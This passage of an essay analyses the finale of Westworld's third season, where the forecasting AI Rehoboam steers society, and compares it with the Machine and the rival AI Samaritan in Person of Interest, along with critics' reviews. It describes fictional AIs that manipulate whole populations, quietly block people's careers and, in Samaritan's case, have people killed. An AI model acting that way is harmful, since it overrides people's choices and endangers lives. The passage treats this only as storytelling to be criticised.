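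A defender of Rehoboam has some good replies. The host who gives the fatal command is a copy of a human, and he gives it after the human William tells him that humans seem to have evolved only to destroy. Rehoboam might also have stopped Hale, since Serac had already exposed her once. Bernard, who has no reason to favor Serac, returns from the Sublime having seen many possible futures, nearly all of them terrible. The A.V. Club's *Westworld goes back to where it all began (again)* describes him as acting on a single slim chance. His forecasts agree with Rehoboam's that humanity is finished, although his are for a world with Hale in it.

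While trying to protect a plan to save humanity, Serac gave Hale, who later conquered it, a reason to hate humans. Den of Geek reports that he killed her family with a car bomb in the third season, during his fight for Delos, and Meinecke says that losing them radicalized her. Dolores shares the blame, because she made Hale as a copy of herself and then left her in danger.

The seven years before Hale's takeover are the closest the series comes to a fair test of the forecast. Society held together during that time, but seven years is too short to disprove a forecast of 50 to 125 years.

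Meinecke compares the season with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which robots wipe out almost all of humanity. She finds that *Westworld* gives its heroes traditional humanist values, such as love, friendship and the courage to think for oneself, but then shows that love and hope are useless against the catastrophe. The only heroine who escapes is Dolores, who passes into the Sublime after she has finished discovering who she is. The writers clearly prefer freedom to safety, but they don't promise that freedom will save anyone.

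HBO cancelled the series before making a fifth season, which was supposed to follow Dolores as she ran one last test in the Sublime to find out whether any sentient life deserved to continue.

### What Nolan and Thé said

Nolan and Denise Thé discussed the third season's ending with TheWrap. Thé compared Dolores to a child who rebels against her parents, grows up, and eventually looks after them. She called the decision to try to free humanity "a really beautiful, kind of transcendent thing". Nolan said they hoped viewers would find it "unexpected and beautiful" that Dolores forgives humans and tries to free them.

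The finale's two writers therefore see Rehoboam as something people needed to get free of. But both praise Dolores for what she tried to do, and neither claims in the interview that people will be better off. Nolan also said the show keeps raising the question of whether she is "the hero or the villain", and that leaving an audience unsure is risky. He didn't describe any such uncertainty about Serac.

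### The Machine in *Person of Interest*

Nolan's earlier series *Person of Interest* (CBS, 2011 to 2016) is also about an AI that watches everyone and predicts what they will do, but there the AI is a hero. A billionaire, Harold Finch, builds the Machine to detect terrorists for the US government. It also detects ordinary murders, which the government considers "irrelevant", and Finch secretly tries to prevent them with help from a former soldier. Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) says the Machine seems sinister at first but becomes sympathetic and even heroic. In the last episode, the soldier dies to save it.

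The Machine spies on people without their consent, and hardly anyone knows it exists, so Nolan doesn't seem to think that surveillance and secrecy are enough to make an AI a villain. The Machine differs from Rehoboam mostly in what happens after a forecast. For most of the series, it gives Finch only a Social Security number. He and his friends have to find out whether the person will be a victim or a killer, and then decide for themselves how to step in. When Rehoboam forecasts Caleb's death, employers turn him down and nobody comes to help.

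In the 2015 Person of Interest episode "If-Then-Else", Finch teaches the Machine to play chess, then warns it never to see the world that way, because people aren't pieces and no one is worth more than anyone else. Westworld's Serac believes almost the opposite. Dolores also treats people as pieces to some extent. The episode in which she takes Caleb to Mexico is called "Passed Pawn", the chess term for a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop, and the pawn is presumably Caleb.

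*Person of Interest* has its own version of Rehoboam, a rival AI called Samaritan that manipulates society on a large scale and has people killed because they might disrupt its plans. Nolan has therefore told the story of the controlling machine twice, and in both cases another AI helps defeat it (in *Westworld*, the hosts). Nolan told Semafor that he made the robots in the film *Interstellar* "loyal, brave, consistent, smart" because audiences were so used to waiting for the ship's computer to turn on the crew.

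In a 2024 interview, he said he wasn't afraid of Evan Rachel Wood's robot character, Dolores. "I'm afraid of humans misusing or being misled by these technologies," he said. Serac misuses Rehoboam to ruin people's lives, and is misled by it to the point of letting it speak for him.

### What critics made of the argument

The finale had the worst reviews of any episode in the series. Rotten Tomatoes gives it an approval rating of 45 percent from 20 critics, many of whom thought it was rushed. The Spool complained that it spent much of its time setting up the fourth season and neglected some of its characters. The A.V. Club thought the last few episodes had undone the good work of the first few, and mocked the way Maeve "suddenly realizes that she's actually a good guy". Even Doux Reviews, which called the season possibly the most impressive so far, thought the season needed more episodes for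 all its characters and ideas.

The hurried ending matters to the show's argument because Maeve and Caleb both have to change their minds about Rehoboam in the last half hour. If their reasons are hard to follow, viewers learn only which side won.

Nussbaum sees a more basic problem than pace. She calls the idea of an AI-run society "a brilliant expansion" of the show's premise, but argues that the writers never thought it through. If Rehoboam holds back people with bad forecasts, she asks, how did William's therapist, whose profile was so bad, get into medical school? Possibly she started her training before Rehoboam existed, which would put it in the 2030s if she is about 45. But Rehoboam has had years since then to move her out of the job, and the season doesn't explain why it didn't.

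Nussbaum also asks why a world run by a machine to protect humanity still has wars, poverty and people who can't get health care. She suggests some answers, for example that an unequal society is easier to control, or that armies are a convenient place to put violent young men with no prospects, but she complains that the show doesn't choose one. The show also never addresses whether Rehoboam is less fair than the system it replaced, in which so much depended on skin color and parents' money. This is a serious omission, because Dolores's case depends on the assumption that Caleb would have had a better chance without the machine.

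Her most damaging criticism is that Caleb's choice at the end is "weightless" and that the show has made safety and freedom seem equally unreal. She contrasts it with the ending of the computer game *Deus Ex* (2000), in which the player chooses whether to merge with an AI and rule the world, hand it to a secret elite, or destroy the global communications network and start a new dark age. She thinks the player's choice means something because of what the hero has been through.

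She is a little hard on Caleb, who has lost his friend, his memories and most of his chances in life to this machine. But she is right that the finale makes the dilemma too simple by presenting safety and freedom as the only options. Once Caleb is in charge, Rehoboam will do what he tells it. He could order it to stop blocking people's careers and to tell him where the outliers are. He could keep it running for a month while other people checked its forecast, or hand it to elected governments. These ideas might all fail, but nobody in the episode mentions them.

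Some reviewers liked the ending for its feeling more than its logic. The Mary Sue thought it relied on emotion and sacrifice and mostly succeeded. Time found "perhaps a more hopeful outlook" in it, with Caleb and Maeve as reinvented heroes. A critic in the SFRA Review (2021) argued that viewers should see the beauty of the whole series despite its obvious faults, as Dolores does with the world. But Inverse's *Westworld’s Prescient Warning Couldn’t Survive The Streaming Wars*, written ten years after the premiere, calls the story outside the parks confusing and boring.

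The Arts Desk found it hard to tell whether Caleb was leading people to freedom or to oblivion. Admirers of the ending can reasonably call this ambiguity deliberate, since real revolutionaries don't know how things will turn out either. That defense works for the burning city and Maeve's borrowed sales pitch, where the uncertainty gives viewers something to think about. It works less well for Caleb's decision, because he has a machine in front of him that can answer his questions, and he asks only the one Serac suggested.
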